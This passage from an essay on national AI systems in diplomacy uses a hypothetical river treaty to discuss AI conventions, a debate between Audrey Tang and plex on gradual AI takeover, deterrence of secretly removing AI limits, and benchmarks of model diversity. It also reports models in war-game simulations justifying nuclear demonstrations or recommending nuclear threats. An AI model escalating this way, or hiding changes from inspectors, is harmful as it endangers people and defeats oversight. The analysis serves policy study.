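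States can keep agreements without sharing values. The river country and its neighbour, for example, don't need the same view of fish to keep a promise about the spawning months. They could agree that AIs must identify themselves as AIs in every letter they write, that neither side will plant hidden instructions in documents, and that no deal takes effect for two weeks. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* suggests that the United States and China discuss common benchmarks for crisis management. Such benchmarks could become a convention even if each country kept its own AI.

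Sanctions are harder to arrange. India and Pakistan signed a treaty on the Indus basin's rivers in 1960 and kept it through several wars, but India, the upstream country, suspended its participation in April 2025 after an attack in Kashmir. Pakistan protested but, being downstream, couldn't hold back water in response. The river country has the same weakness, so it would need other states to punish a breach. Even if a patchwork treats all its members as equals, the strongest may have the most freedom to break its rules.

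### Whether many AIs would stay separate

Audrey Tang, who proposed the local AI stewards, discussed this problem with plex, who works on AI safety and writes under that name. Tang hopes that many AI systems with limited tasks can cooperate without any of them taking over. plex thinks such an arrangement would probably collapse once some of the systems became much more capable than people.

plex argues that a more capable agent can steer events towards a future in which it has even more influence, so a small lead tends to grow. Systems that spend less on looking after people will also outcompete those that spend more. A rule requiring every AI to care for some humans would not solve this, because the competitors would satisfy it as cheaply as they could. Nor does anyone need to plan a takeover. Companies and governments could hand over one decision after another because each step was convenient,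 until people had little influence left.

Tang replied that governments can change incentives. When governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, industry had few replacements ready, and the deadline pushed companies to develop them. Tang also wants to make defence easier than attack, so that a group that keeps its AI within limits doesn't become an easy target. plex answered that the substitutes had turned out to be fairly cheap, and that no society has ever held back a technology as valuable as AI.

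They agreed on more than one might expect. Both want a stable system at the top that prevents very bad outcomes and leaves plenty of freedom beneath it. They disagree mainly about whether many limited AIs can get there before an unlimited one wins, and this depends partly on how easily others can catch a cheat. Suppose a country gains g by secretly removing the limits on its AI, others catch it with probability d, and the sanction costs it s. Cheating doesn't pay if

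d × s > g

With a gain of 10 and a sanction of 30, the others have to catch more than one cheat in three to deter cheating. plex believes that hiding such a change is much easier than detecting it, which would make d, the chance of detection, small. Inspections and officials who report their own government might raise it.

GPT-5.2's record in Payne's games seems to support plex, because it lost every time it showed restraint against the other models in games without a deadline. But those games had no inspectors and no other countries to punish an aggressor. Tang could accept that they illustrate what may happen without conventions, but they don't test whether conventions would have helped.

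plex is mostly concerned with AI far more capable than people, but a milder version of the problem could affect the ministry today. If the neighbour's AI answers every letter within an hour and gets good deals by doing so, the ministry will be tempted to skip its hearings in the villages. Nobody would have decided to abandon the custom, but after a few hurried negotiations it might be gone.

The two AIs could also become one in practice. The ministries might let them adjust the river's flow together every week, within limits that gradually widen, because joint control wastes less water. After ten years a single system would be managing the river, and neither country could easily take back control of its half. Countries can choose to merge some of their powers, as six European states did in 1951 when they signed a treaty, later ratified by their parliaments, that put their coal and steel under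 a common authority. The people living along the river, however, might never have voted on joint control.

### Many flags on one model

A hundred national AIs may be less diverse than they look, since more than half of the national models Counterpoint counted are adapted from foreign ones. Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries and allies that share suppliers and model families may all fail in the same way at once. If five allies ask their AIs whether a radar echo is a missile and get the same answer, they may mistake a single opinion for five independent ones.

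Models from different developers can also give similar answers, depending on the subject. Jensen and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of their eight American and Chinese models. They found significant differences in 27 pairs on nuclear crises, 10 on arms control and 5 on stopping other countries' nuclear programmes. On whether a country should seek nuclear weapons itself, nearly every answer was no, so no pair differed, though that agreement may be welcome.

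The differences did not follow national lines. Of the eight models, GLM recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons most often in the crises, in 23% of its answers, and ERNIE did so least often, in 8%. Chinese companies made both models, so a buyer can't predict a model's advice from its developer's nationality.

Governments could measure how diverse their AIs are by giving two national AIs the same hundred disputes, several times each. The repetition is needed because a model can easily change its answer between runs, as the nuclear benchmark showed. If the two AIs disagree with each other no more often than each disagrees with itself, they differ only in name and style. The testers should also include disputes that neither government has prepared for, since fine-tuning may have changed the AIs' answers only on familiar disputes.

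Two AIs that interpret "a tenth of the flow" the same way are less likely to sign a deal that their governments later dispute. To get this benefit, the countries can define the phrase in the treaty. Any model can use that definition, so the countries don't need to share a model and its blind spots.

### Performing a national character

An AI that has to act like a particular nation may exaggerate that nation's character. Payne's simulation gave each leader a personality, and the leader of State Beta was unpredictable and willing to take risks. In one game Gemini, playing this leader, cited a reputation for "refusing to be intimidated" to help justify a nuclear demonstration. In other games it described its unpredictability as a tool. Payne didn't run the same games without the personalities, so the results don't show how much of the aggression they caused.

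Real countries' names may have a similar effect. In the CSIS benchmark, models gave North Korea three times as much nuclear advice as the United States in otherwise identical crises. Some of the difference may reflect North Korea's actual policy, and some may reflect decades of foreign journalism about the country. A North Korean ministry that used such a model would get advice based partly on what outsiders expect of North Korea. If it followed the advice, it would confirm those expectations, and later models would learn from news reports of what it did.

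The river country faces a less dramatic risk. Suppose its AI is always patient because its builders believe that patience is the national character. The neighbour's AI concludes that the river people never lose their temper, and makes a slightly worse offer each year. When people in the delta block the road to the dam, the neighbour's officials suspect a plot, because their AI has told them that the river people don't do such things. People who deal with one another directly often find out that a foreign colleague is funny, tired or privately in favour of the dam, and officials who know the other country only through its AI would have fewer chances to do so.

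A defender of national AI can answer that diplomats already act out their country's character, and that a predictable manner helps others understand what a letter means. This is a good reason to keep customs that help the neighbour predict what the river people will do, such as consulting the villages before any reply about water. The neighbour can plan for that delay without believing anything about the river people's temperament. But instructing the AI to be proud and slow to trust doesn't help the neighbour plan, and may lead the AI to find insults in an ordinary letter.
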